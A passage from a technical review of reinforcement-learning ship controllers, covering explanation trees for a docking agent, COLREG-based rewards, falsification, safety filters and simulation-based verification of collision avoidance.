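            yes                    no
             |                      |
  thrust = 0.3d - 10v + 5    thrust = 0.4d - 40v + 2
```

At 100 metres and 2 metres per second, the left formula gives 30 − 20 + 5 = 15 kN ahead. Distance's share is +60 percent and speed's is −40 percent. At 40 metres and 1 metre per second, the right formula gives 16 − 40 + 2 = −22 kN, or 22 kN astern, and the shares are +29 and −71 percent. For the same command, SHAP gave shares of about +16 and −84 percent. Neither split is wrong; they differ because SHAP measures each input against a typical state and the tree's formula measures it against zero.

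A small movement of the ship can abruptly change both the tree's prediction and its explanation. Suppose the ship in the example moves from 51 metres to 49 while its speed stays at 1 metre per second. The tree's prediction jumps from 10 kN ahead to 18 kN astern. The formula for the shares leaves out the questions that led to the leaf, so it now gives speed most of the credit, although only the distance has changed. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and observed abrupt changes of this kind in their own trees. The network's functions are continuous, so its commands can change steeply but cannot jump.

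Measuring inputs against zero can also mislead at the quay. Once the ship had arrived, the tree assigned most of the importance to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct, because those inputs were changing while the distance to the berthing point was almost constant. But that distance is close to zero at the berth, so its assigned importance would be small even if the network reacted strongly to a drift of half a metre. An operator could wrongly conclude that the controller had stopped using the ship's position.

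### Building the trees

To build a tree, the researchers let the network dock the simulated ship many times and record the ship's states and the network's commands. A program then tries splitting the data in two at various values of each input, fits a separate formula to each part and keeps the split that reduces the error most. It repeats this until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves or the remaining groups of data are too small. Because the program chooses each split without considering later ones, it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one.

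The first published tree, with 681 leaves, was very sensitive to the choice of data. The researchers had to build a tree, let it steer, collect more data from the runs it failed, and rebuild it, repeating this for ten rounds. Their later trees use knowledge of how ships are steered, splitting first by position and heading relative to the berth, then by the nearest obstacle, and then by speed. This made the extra rounds unnecessary and cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds. The new trees were also smaller and more accurate.

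| Tree | Most questions before a leaf | Average error, first stern thruster's force | Average error, its angle | Average error, bow thruster's force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 681 leaves, free order | 15 | 15.8 kN | 16.6° | 9.1 kN |
| 467 leaves, free order | 16 | 11.9 kN | 7.9° | 3.8 kN |
| 100 leaves, set order | 11 | 4.6 kN | 3.4° | 1.8 kN |
| 312 leaves, set order | 12 | 3.6 kN | 2.5° | 1.3 kN |

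A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it matches its network. For the 312-leaf tree, the average error in each command is about 1 to 2 percent of the command's range. The researchers tested the tree on runs from 150 starting points that they had not used to build it, so the low error is not simply due to memorisation.

This accuracy requires a tree that is hard to read. Each of its 312 leaves contains five formulas of nine numbers, which makes 14,040 coefficients in total. A person can follow one path and check one command by hand, but could not keep the whole tree in mind. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues concede that even their 100-leaf tree is too large for that.

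### Answers to "what if?"

A seafarer may care less about percentages than about what would have made the ship act differently. A *counterfactual explanation* shows this by giving a similar state in which the command would have been quite different. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses the 312-leaf tree to find such states. The program starts with the leaves closest to the current one. In each, it looks for a state that changes the command as much as possible while changing the inputs as little as possible, and preferably only a few of them. It then runs the network on that state and reports the resulting command.

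The last step corrects a weakness of the attributions, because the answer no longer depends on the tree's accuracy. In the two-leaf example, according to the tree, moving the ship out by two metres would change the thrust from astern to ahead. If the network's command hardly changes, the developer learns that the jump comes from the tree, not the network. The answer is true of the network, though there may be a better example that the tree did not lead to.

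Explanations of the docking controller's actions took an average of 0.036 seconds each to compute on a laptop processor, measured over 250 states. That is fast enough for use while the ship is moving, but a person could not read them at that rate.

Some answers describe impossible states. A ship cannot move ten metres closer to the quay while its distance to the nearest obstacle stays the same, but a program that treats the inputs as independent may propose that. For a simpler system, a balancing pendulum, the researchers solved the problem by describing its position with an angle instead of two coordinates. They expect a solution to be much harder for docking, where some relationships between inputs may be unknown.

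Counterfactuals can also help a developer find places to test. If a tiny change of position produces a very different command, that part of the harbour may require precise steering, or the policy may be unstable there. The developer cannot tell which from the explanation alone, but could find out by running a few hundred simulated dockings through that spot.

### Displays for developers and seafarers

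Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for seafarers or remote operators. A developer wants to see unusual cases and can study a simulated docking for as long as necessary. A seafarer has to decide quickly whether to intervene, may be in personal danger and has other instruments to watch.

The developer's display plots every input, command and attribution for each step of a docking. Shading marks the gap between the network's command and the tree's prediction, so a developer can see where the explanation is unreliable. The seafarer's display shows the ship in the harbour, with its thruster forces drawn on it. It sums the attributions across all five commands and groups them under distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

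This makes the display easier to read but removes important information. The calculation adds the five commands without their plus and minus signs, so a long bar for "obstacles" could mean that the ship is moving away from the quay or towards it. The researchers also warn that high importance for velocity does not mean high velocity, which a tired operator could easily forget.

No seafarers or developers tested the displays for the paper, and the researchers left such tests to future work. Their counterfactual paper also leaves open how far its explanations improve people's understanding. An NTNU master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), applied SHAP and LIME to a similar agent and likewise left open how to put the insights to practical use. The displays are still proposals, and the NTNU work provides evidence more about computing explanations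 than about people understanding them. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether explanations help a supervisor on a moving ship.

### Is an explanation evidence of safety?

The argument for using these trees in approval is that an examiner can read them, unlike the network's 166,000 parameters. If the tree gives nearly the same commands as the network, studying the tree should show what the network will do. Gjærum (2023) writes in the doctoral thesis *Machine learning in robotics* that the validity of the explanations depends on how similar the tree is to the network.

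An average error is a poor measure of that similarity. If the tree is wrong by 100 kN in one state out of a thousand, just before contact with the quay, this adds only 0.1 kN to its average error. The published figures suggest occasional large errors. For the first stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree has an average error of 3.6 kN but a standard deviation of 7.8 kN, as one would expect if most errors are tiny and a few are large. An applicant could provide much better evidence by reporting the largest errors within, say, 20 metres of the quay.

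The simulated dockings support the same conclusion. The researchers let the trees steer from the same starting points as the network. On a route close to the harbour's edge, the network docked successfully and all three trees failed, including the 312-leaf one. For another difficult run, the paper's text and captions disagree about whether the two better trees failed. This test is harsher than the trees' intended use, because when a tree steers, each small error changes the next state and the errors build up, whereas a tree that only explains always starts from the network's actual state. In many of the runs that only the first tree failed, it had followed nearly the same path as the network, and Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas reasonably argue that its explanations were still useful.

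More worryingly, they found that the tree differed most from the network in runs where the network failed. They suggest that the tree may have had too little data from those situations or too few leaves to cover them, or that the network may never have found a good strategy. The explanations were therefore least reliable for the decisions that an accident investigator would most want to understand.

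The researchers propose raising an alarm when the tree and the network disagree. The idea is promising but has two problems. The first tree's errors were usually highest at the start of a run, far from the harbour, so the alarm might often sound when nothing was wrong. The tree also learns from the network's own commands. If the network regularly approaches too fast and the data include many such approaches, the tree will copy the mistake and no alarm will sound. The alarm can detect unfamiliar situations, but it is not an independent check on the policy.

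Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not make the ship safe. A tree could match the network exactly and show that speed gets almost no weight within 30 metres of the quay. The explanation would be accurate, but the ship would still hit the quay if it arrived too fast. Someone has to recognise that speed should count for more there, because the tree includes no standard for judging the network's reasons.

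The usual reply is that explanations contribute to safety by helping developers find and fix faults. A developer who sees that speed has a low weight can run a hundred fast approaches, confirm the fault, change the reward and retrain the controller.

The reply describes sound engineering practice, but the docking papers give little direct support for it. Their closest example is the disagreement between tree and network, which points a developer to starting positions that the network handles badly. Rørvik's most instructive repair was an extra reward, added because the agent visibly hesitated near the quay.

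An explanation is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. It could also help an applicant meet paragraph 10.4 of the IMO's code, which covers explainable software, if the applicant shows that the explanations accurately describe the network in the situations that matter.

A more radical option is to discard the network and let the tree steer. The explanation would then be exact, because the tree would be the controller. An examiner could also calculate the largest thrust that the tree can command in a region, since a linear formula reaches its extremes at the region's corners. The Trondheim trees did not steer well enough for this, but newer methods may. *ORCAID* (2026) builds trees whose questions can combine several inputs, and tests them on tasks with up to 17 inputs and six outputs, more than the docking agent has. Its rules could match or improve on the original network, and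 it lists checking such rules against formal requirements as planned work. The tests did not include a ship, and a readable controller would still need the same docking trials as any other.

### Learned docking since then

Later simulations include some of the difficulties Rørvik's left out. Coveliers-Munzi (2025), in *Dock-to-Dock Motion Control for Autonomous Vessels*, compared a learned controller with a conventional one for inland waterways. The learned controller docked significantly faster and handled stronger side winds, but it struggled with docking situations not covered in training. A hybrid of the two was easier to interpret but performed less well. Only the conventional controller went through initial tests on a real vessel.

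In *Learning to Dock*, Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem with underwater vehicles, whose handling changes with the payload. Also working in simulation, they varied the conditions during training and gave some controllers a record of recent events, so that the controllers could adapt to an unfamiliar load.

Learned controllers have been tested on real vessels, the largest of which was a ferry. *Automatic, cooperative maneuvering of watercraft within ports* (Marx et al.) cites a 2023 paper by Higo, Sakano and colleagues, who tested a learned berthing system on that large ferry. The system follows a planned path, which is a narrower job than the Trondheim agent's, and an examiner can inspect the path separately. *Collision probability reduction method for tracking control in automatic docking / berthing* (2022) takes a similar approach, with a controller that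 learned to avoid deviations from the path that could cause a collision. The controller lowered the collision probability in simulation, while an experiment with a model ship tested how well it followed the path.

*Autonomous unmanned surface vehicle docking using large language model guide reinforcement learning* (2025) reported higher docking success rates in simulation and real-world experiments. The system consults a language model only when necessary, which saves computing time, but an approver must also assess a second opaque model.

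According to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026), the container ship *Zhi Fei* docked autonomously for the first time in February 2026, almost four years after entering service. Conventional controllers can also dock vessels autonomously, so such a docking is evidence for learned control only if the operator discloses that a learned policy chose the commands.

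Two field studies from 2026 are useful mainly for their methods. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) adjusted a simulator with measurements from a real vessel, trained policies in it and ran them on that vessel in a river without further training. The policies held a position and followed a path, two of the skills that docking requires. The paper cautions that putting measured values into a simulator does not guarantee better results on the water.

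*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a vessel that collects floating waste. The researchers first ran the same programmed trials in simulation and on the water, with simulated bottle detections in both, so any difference came from the vessel, its thrusters or its position data rather than the camera. They then repeated the task with real bottles and camera detections. A docking developer could use the same sequence to test control and perception separately before combining them. In these trials, though, a person took over by remote control to return the vessel to shore for unloading.

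## Collision-avoidance controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a docking controller, which steers towards a fixed quay, a collision-avoidance controller has to follow COLREG while dealing with ships whose officers make their own decisions. Researchers first tried to teach networks the rules through the reward alone. Later work adds a search for encounters that the network gets wrong, or a separate algorithm that blocks dangerous commands.

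### Putting the rules into the reward

*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer and Rasheed, 2020) describes a controller trained to follow a path and avoid other vessels under COLREG, using PPO, the algorithm behind the Trondheim docking agent. The policy learns whatever behavior earns the highest total reward, so how the vessel behaves depends heavily on how the reward weighs progress against keeping safe distances and obeying the rules.

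In the earlier crossing encounter, ship A heads north at 12 knots and has to give way to ship B. After five minutes, A turns to starboard, holds the new course for 14 minutes and then steers back towards its route for another 14. The engineers subtract 1 point for each minute of delay and 100 for a collision. They also decide that a turn of less than 20 degrees is not "substantial" and penalise the policy for it.

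| Turn | Closest distance to B | Delay | Points with a fine of 1 | Points with a fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.37 nautical miles | 0.4 minutes | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| 20° | 0.74 nautical miles | 1.7 minutes | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 30° | 1.1 nautical miles | 3.8 minutes | −3.8 | −3.8 |

With a penalty of 1, the policy gets more reward by breaking the rule than by following it, so it would learn to turn by 10 degrees, or by even less as long as it didn't hit B. A penalty of 5 fixes this, but the reward is then highest for a turn of exactly 20 degrees, so a small steering error puts the vessel in breach. With a very large penalty, the policy could learn to avoid traffic altogether and arrive very late.

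Published rewards contain similar trade-offs. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) give a simulated two-metre boat 30 points for each metre of progress and deduct 300 for a collision. They also deduct up to 3 points per step for each other boat on course to pass within four metres in the next 12 seconds. A boat heading straight for its goal at the controller's average speed earns about 3.8 points per step, which is more than the most it can lose per step for approaching one other boat. Only the collision penalty and the loss of later progress therefore give the policy a reason to turn. The formula has no COLREG term, so it does not favour turning to starboard over turning to port.

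*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a baseline policy with a fixed bonus for each COLREG-compliant command it gave while there was a risk of collision. The policy could in principle collect more bonuses by staying in a risky encounter for longer. It reached its goal without a collision in 83 percent of runs along a simulated coastline and 77 percent in a simulated port. The paper's own method, which removes dangerous headings from the policy's options, succeeded in 93 and 90 percent of runs, respectively. With three trained networks per method and ten test voyages per network, the coastline difference is about three voyages and could be due to chance.

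An examiner can repeat this kind of arithmetic on a reward formula to find bad incentives, but can find out what the policy learned only by testing it.

### Stating a duty so that a computer can score it

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, express COLREG duties in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must happen and within what time. They cover the three encounters in which the controlled ship has to give way. In words, their formula is roughly:

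- At every moment of the voyage, if an encounter begins and lasts 60 seconds,
- then at some point between 60 and 135 seconds after it began, the ship must be at least 20 degrees off its original course,
- and at some point between 60 and 210 seconds, the ships must no longer be on a collision course.

The turn has to be to starboard in a crossing or head-on encounter, and can go either way when overtaking. Two ships are on a collision course if, at their current course and speed, they would come within 1.8 kilometres of each other in the next seven minutes. By this standard even ship A's 20-degree turn is too small, because A passes about 1.4 kilometres from B. These thresholds are explicit, so an Administration that prefers other numbers can challenge them.

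A yes-or-no verdict is little help to a computer searching for bad encounters, so STL also provides a *robustness score*. The score is positive if the ship obeys the formula and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the margin. Müller and colleagues convert the margins to seconds so that angles, distances and speeds can be compared. Their simulated ship can turn by at most 0.86 degrees per second. A 30-degree turn exceeds the required 20 degrees by 10, so it scores 10 / 0.86, or about +12 seconds. A 10-degree turn scores about −12 seconds, and no turn scores about −23.

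The scores are then combined. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher. An "always" requirement gets its lowest score over the whole period, and an "at some point" requirement gets its highest score within the time allowed. If a ship scores +12 for turning far enough but −4 because it never gets off the collision course, its overall score is −4.

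Because the formula applies only if the ship encounters another vessel, a ship that never does so satisfies it automatically. Müller and colleagues therefore keep two scores, one for how close the situation came to being an encounter and one for how well the ship handled it.

### Training on the encounters it gets wrong

Falsification means searching for a case in which a system breaks its specification. In this study, the search runs during training:

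1. The program picks starting positions at random and makes a first guess at how the other ship will move.
2. It runs the current policy against that ship and calculates both scores.
3. If there was no encounter, it changes the other ship's movements to bring one about. If there was, it changes them to lower the policy's score.
4. It stops when the policy breaks a rule, or after 320 attempts.
5. The result goes into a pool of training encounters. The policy trains on the pool, and the search starts again against the improved policy.

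The other ship has to obey COLREG throughout. Otherwise the search could produce scenarios in which that ship rams the policy's ship, and the policy would learn little from them about its own duties.

The researchers compared three search algorithms with a baseline trained on random encounters. They tuned the training settings for the baseline over 90 runs and reused them for the other policies, which if anything favours the baseline. Each method produced ten networks. The first test used 10,000 random scenarios, and the second used 10,000 from the pools that the searches had built.

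| Result | Trained on random encounters | Trained with falsification (range over three searches) |
|---|---|---|
| **Random scenarios** | | |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Obeyed the formula, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Runs with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Obeyed the formula, runs with an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| **Scenarios from the searches** | | |
| Obeyed the formula, all runs | 57.6% | at least 86.7% |
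| Obeyed the formula, runs with an encounter | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The baseline's 95.7 percent compliance rate is inflated because four-fifths of its runs contained no encounter. When it had to give way, it failed more than one time in five. Approvers should always ask how many of the runs behind a compliance rate tested the rule.

The improvement from 78 to about 90 percent also needs careful interpretation, because the retrained policies got into more encounters. The share of all random runs with a breach fell only from 4.3 to about 3.5 percent. The gain is much clearer in the hard scenarios. These came from the training pools, so each policy may have trained on a few of them, but with 30 pools to draw on, that overlap probably explains little of such a large gain.

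The retrained policy reached the goal in fewer than half its runs. Müller and colleagues see a trade-off between compliance and progress, and their example tracks show the retrained policy making wider detours. Some of the failed runs may have run out of time, because a run lasts 20 minutes and the goal is 8 to 12 kilometres away. Even so, no shipowner would buy a controller like this, and retraining it to arrive more often might make it less compliant.

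All of this work uses simulations with two ships. The formula doesn't test the duties of a stand-on ship, and the simulations include no boat that ignores the rules. Falsification can find breaches, but it can't prove that there are none.

### Allowing only lawful commands

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) aim to prove that a learned policy follows traffic rules. Before the policy chooses a command, their program identifies the commands that comply with the formalised rules and removes the rest, both during training and afterwards. If a collision becomes likely because the other ship fails to act, an emergency controller takes over with a last-minute manoeuvre.

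The program judges when a collision is likely by calculating every position the other ship could reach, given its maximum speed and acceleration. This is much more cautious than assuming the ship will continue straight ahead. In simulated tests, the restricted policy always followed the rules and never collided, while policies that had learned the rules only through their reward often broke them and sometimes collided.

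The proof assumes open sea, one other ship, no measurement errors, and a simple model of the controlled ship that matches reality. The limit of one other ship comes from COLREG. When three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third, and the rules do not specify which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff restrict themselves to two ships for this reason, and Müller and colleagues do the same. Someone, presumably the IMO, would have to settle such conflicts before compliance in traffic could be proved.

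### Looking 25 seconds ahead

A *safety filter* checks each command from the policy and alters it only if it would break a safety constraint. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, built one at NTNU for a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

- find the sequence of commands whose first command is closest to the policy's,
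- such that the predicted vessel stays at least a set distance from every obstacle for the next 25 seconds,
- and ends in a state from which a simple backup controller could keep it safe indefinitely.

The filter uses model predictive control (MPC), but its goal is to change the policy's actions as little as possible rather than to follow a route. The last condition matters because a boat can be clear of a rock after 25 seconds and still be moving too fast to avoid hitting it.

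Training tested the filter well because an untrained network makes terrible decisions. With fixed obstacles, the ordinary policy crashed in about 40 percent of its early runs, while the policy with the filter never crashed. An approver could run a similar test by connecting a filter to a deliberately bad policy. If the filter still prevents collisions, the evidence for it doesn't depend on which network it is used with and would still apply after retraining.

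Vaaler and colleagues then tested the trained policies 100 times in each of three settings based on the Norwegian coast, with recorded ship traffic. In the Trondheim fjord, the filter reduced the collision rate from 17 percent to zero. With the filter, there was one collision in the narrow entrance to the fjord and two among the islets of Sørbuøya. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair because the filter knew the speeds of the other ships and the unfiltered policy did not.

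The collision in the fjord entrance is instructive. The filter assumed that other ships would continue in a straight line, and one of them turned towards the vessel at close range. (The recorded ships could not react to the vessel, whereas a real crew might have.)

Changing the policy's commands as little as possible also has a drawback under COLREG. The filter often intervened only when the vessel was already very close to the obstacle. Rule 16 requires early and substantial action, so a ship that avoids collisions this way could still break the rules. Neither the reward nor the filter in this study includes the COLREG duties.

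The policy may also come to depend on the filter. Vaaler and colleagues trained several policies with the filter on and tested them with it off. A policy trained without a penalty for dangerous behaviour avoided collisions in only 23 percent of runs, while one penalised whenever the filter corrected it avoided them in 94 percent. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) also includes a reward term for safety violations. An applicant who wants to count the policy and the filter as two layers of protection should test each without the other.

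### Control barrier functions

Zhang, Chai and colleagues use a filter that doesn't simulate the future at all. It relies on a *control barrier function*, a number H calculated from the present situation that is positive or zero when the boat is safe. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dH/dt + kH ≥ 0

where dH/dt is the rate at which H changes and k is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never drops below zero.

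As a simple example, suppose a boat that can change speed instantly is heading for a moored barge and has to stay 2.2 metres away, so H is the distance minus 2.2 metres. With k = 1 per second, the boat may approach at up to 3 metres per second when it is 5.2 metres away and 1 metre per second at 3.2 metres. It must have stopped by the time it is 2.2 metres away.

Real boats control thrust, not speed, so the paper's H has to include the boat's motion:

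H = passing term − (closing speed)² + braking term + turning term

The passing term is large when the other boat is moving across the line of sight and will pass clear. The braking term comes from the formula for stopping distance, and the turning term from the time the boat needs for a quarter turn. Uncertainty about the other boat's position reduces the passing term. The older velocity obstacle method forbids any velocity that would lead to a collision if both boats kept their velocities indefinitely. Accounting for braking and turning leaves more options, which the filter may need when many boats are nearby.

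Ten times a second, the filter chooses the thrust and turning force that

- minimise (change in thrust)² + 2 × (change in turning force)²,
- subject to the barrier condition for each nearby boat and the limits of the engines.

It measures these changes relative to the policy's command plus a small push to starboard, which grows when another boat approaches head-on or crosses from the right. The controller accounts for COLREG only through this push. The whole calculation takes about 3.4 milliseconds.

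Zhang, Chai and colleagues prove that the boat keeps its distance, but only from one other boat moving at constant velocity, and only if some permitted command always satisfies the barrier condition. With ten boats nearby, an approver would worry that no such command exists. The method therefore lets the optimisation violate the condition, with a penalty, when dense traffic might otherwise leave it without a solution. Vaaler and colleagues soften their constraints for the same reason. Both filters are designed to prevent collisions but don't guarantee it in dense traffic, where a guarantee would be most useful.

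### Learning from unreliable positions

The same paper also changes how the policy learns. In PPO, a second network called the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the policy improves by comparing its results with that estimate. The critic receives estimated positions of the other boats and an estimate of how accurate those positions are. If the second estimate is too high, the critic learns from inaccurate positions as though they were accurate.

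The researchers calculate a trust factor between 0 and 1 by comparing the claimed accuracy with recent errors, and give less weight to examples with low trust. They tested the resulting policy with three to six other boats and a three-second period of delayed and very noisy measurements. It succeeded in 91.4 percent of runs, compared with 79.7 percent for ordinary PPO and 86.1 percent for the best learned alternative. The difference between the new policy and the best learned alternative was not statistically significant.

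Adding the new barrier filter raised the success rate further, from 83.6 to 93.6 percent over tests with three to ten boats. An existing barrier filter, CBF-VO, raised it to 88.0 percent. The policy had trained with at most six other boats. With ten, it succeeded in 82.0 percent of 200 runs using the new filter, compared with 68.5 percent using CBF-VO.

The setting is extremely crowded, with eleven two-metre boats in a square 32 metres wide. That is equivalent to eleven 200-metre ships in a square 3.2 kilometres wide. An 18 percent failure rate there doesn't imply a similar rate in normal traffic. It also can't be compared with the three collisions in 300 runs at NTNU, because each team chose its own traffic.

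The COLREG result is more troubling. The researchers counted a head-on or give-way crossing encounter as compliant if the boat acted early and substantially, kept a safe distance, resolved the encounter and passed on a valid side. The policy complied in 49.0 percent of encounters on its own and 52.3 percent with the filter. "Success" in these papers generally means arriving without a collision, so a controller can succeed most of the time while handling nearly half of its encounters incorrectly.

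This is not very surprising, since the reward has no COLREG term and there is only a weak bias toward starboard. A stronger bias might raise compliance, but in crowded waters it could also steer the boat into another vessel.

### Does the network need to be there?

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), by Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues at Texas A&M University and the classification society ABS, describes a program that avoids collisions without a learned controller. The program starts with the velocity that would take the ship towards its goal, then finds the closest velocity to it that avoids every nearby ship on the side COLREGs requires, allowing for bounded errors in those ships' positions and speeds. It also treats shallow areas as obstacles, covering them with circles.

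The optimisation is much like the barrier filter's, but it starts from a plain course to the goal instead of a network's command. In two simulated encounters the ship stayed at least 552 metres from the others, and each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds. If no safe velocity exists, the program orders the ship to stop. A loaded ship can't stop quickly, and as it slows it may pass through velocities the program has just ruled out.

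Two encounters are very little evidence, but every part of this method can be inspected. A developer who wants a network on the bridge should be able to explain what it adds. The best answer so far is that it performs better in confined or crowded water. In the port scenario, Cui and colleagues' policy succeeded in 90 percent of runs and a simple geometric controller in 67 percent. Zhang, Chai and colleagues also tested an MPC controller, which succeeded in only 33.6 percent of runs and took about 300 milliseconds per command, three times the limit for controlling the boat. In both cases, though, the researchers were testing a learned method they had designed, and may have put less effort into tuning the other controllers. A fairer test would put a simple course-keeper and a trained network behind the same filter and measure how much worse the course-keeper does.

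The methods also differ in how much an approver can check without relying on test results.

| Method | Open to inspection | Left to tests | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification (Müller and colleagues) | The formula and the encounters found | Whether the network still breaks the rules | Simulation |
| Lawful commands only (Krasowski and Althoff) | The formal rules and the proof | Whether real ships and sensors fit the assumptions | Simulation |
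| Predictive filter (Vaaler and colleagues) | The constraints and the vessel model | How often the filter has to relax its constraints, and all COLREG duties | Simulation |
| Barrier filter (Zhang, Chai and colleagues) | The barrier function and the vessel model | The same, with a partial push towards COLREG | Simulation |
| Removing dangerous headings (Cui and colleagues) | The test applied to each heading | How the vessel responds to the chosen heading, and all COLREG duties | Simulation and one vessel at sea |
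| No network (Patil and colleagues) | The whole controller | Whether the ship can follow the chosen velocities | Simulation |

None of these methods makes the network readable. A filter reduces the need to read it, because the approver can concentrate on a few equations and a vessel model. But the network still determines the manoeuvre whenever the filter does not intervene, which is the case for most of a voyage and most of what COLREG requires.

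### Bad models and missing boats

The main objection to filters is that they depend on their vessel model and their sensors. If the real ship turns more slowly than the model predicts, a command that looks safe may not be. If the radar misses a kayak, the filter has no constraint for it and will allow a course straight through it.

Cui and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and then, in a sea trial, ran it without further training on a 17-ton vessel at 10 knots. Each second, a safety check removed headings that it predicted would lead to a collision within a few seconds, and the policy chose from the rest. The full system reached its goals without a collision. A version whose network had no memory of recent steps steered erratically and collided, even though the same check was running. The researchers explain that the check assumes the vessel moves in a straight line, which a heavy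 vessel doesn't do.

In the trial, the coastline and fixed obstacles were simulated, and an operator sat in the cabin, ready to take over. Other vessels were real, but the system received their positions through AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast them. The paper compares example tracks and doesn't give a failure rate at sea.

Sensor data can also be unreliable. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, note that crews can switch AIS off and that it can carry false signals. Rain, haze, darkness and glare degrade camera images. Waves cause clutter on radar, and S-band radar, which copes best with bad weather, has a lower resolution for small targets.

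Defenders of filters can answer that engineers can measure these errors and allow for them. Turning and stopping trials show how much the model's predictions differ from the ship's actual motion, and tests with buoys and small boats show how accurate the sensors are. Engineers can then widen the filter's margins, as Zhang, Chai and colleagues and Patil and colleagues both do for position errors. No comparable trial shows how wrong a policy network might be in an encounter that was not in its training.

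Safety margins work well for errors of a known size, but they take up room. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres in a minute, so a filter that allows for any turn by another ship has to avoid an area that extends hundreds of metres further with each minute of look-ahead. In a busy strait, this may soon leave the controller with no permitted commands.

Wider margins also do not protect against a boat that no sensor has detected. A policy and a filter that rely on the same sensor data would hardly count as independent layers of protection. The ferry whose steering software and display relied on one camera network had the same weakness. Giving the filter its own radar while the policy uses cameras would be more convincing. The applicant would then have to show how often the radar and cameras fail at once, for instance in heavy rain, which degrades both.

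## Testing collision avoidance in simulation

Tests are needed to answer important questions about most of the collision-avoidance controllers built so far, such as how a network handles a third ship or how often a filter has to relax its limits. An approver who cannot read a controller's rules can still run it through thousands of simulated encounters and watch what it does.

### The test bench

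On a test bench, the real control software steers a simulated ship. Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues (2020), in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, describe a prototype that connects a simulator to a navigation system and automatically assesses how well the system follows COLREG. A later design by DNV researchers has roughly these parts:

```
  Test manager: sets up the encounter
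        |
        v
  Simulator: own ship, other ships, wind, current, sensors
        |                            ^
        | positions, radar,          | rudder and
        | camera images              | engine commands
        v                            |
  Control software under test -------+

  Evaluator: scores the recorded tracks
```

*Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for simulation tests in which the other ships can have their own controllers. These controllers may follow the collision regulations (COLREG) fully, partly or not at all.

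Suppliers rarely want to hand over their code. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) therefore package each part of the simulated ship, such as the hull, the rudder or the collision-avoidance software, as a separate compiled program. The programs exchange inputs and outputs at fixed times without revealing the code inside them. This lets an examiner replace one collision-avoidance system with another without rebuilding the test setup.

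The examiner also has to decide what data the controller receives. If the simulator supplies the exact position of every ship, the test covers only steering. Supplying radar echoes and camera images instead also tests perception, but how well depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

### Scoring an encounter

People can't review 100,000 encounters by hand, so a program has to evaluate them. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) defines formulas for eight COLREG rules in signal temporal logic, the language that Müller and colleagues used to train their policies. Each formula gives a score between −1 and 1, and a negative score means the ship broke the rule.

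The most useful addition is a formula for the stand-on ship, which Müller and colleagues left out. The formula depends on how many minutes remain before the two ships are closest. With the suggested limits, the stand-on ship must hold its course and speed until seven minutes remain. It may then manoeuvre, and it must do so once five minutes remain. The other ship should never come within the two-minute limit.

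In the worked example, a 150-metre ship meets one ship head-on while another crosses from its port side. It has to turn to starboard for the first and hold its course for the second, and neither of the other ships takes avoiding action. The researchers scored two responses, one in which the ship turns to starboard and one in which it steers a full circle before turning.

| Rule | Turn: head-on ship | Turn: crossing ship | Circle, then turn: head-on ship | Circle, then turn: crossing ship |
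|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, avoiding immediate danger | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8, clear action and safe distance | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 14, head-on | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 15, crossing | – | −0.13 | – | 0.01 |
| 17, standing on | – | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The simple turn fails because it passes too close behind the crossing ship. The full circle passes every rule, some only barely. It even gets full marks for standing on, although that duty is meant to let the other ship predict what will happen, and few officers would predict a full circle. This may be because the formula permits manoeuvres after the seven-minute limit. An approver could check the formulas by having experienced officers judge a sample of the same tracks.

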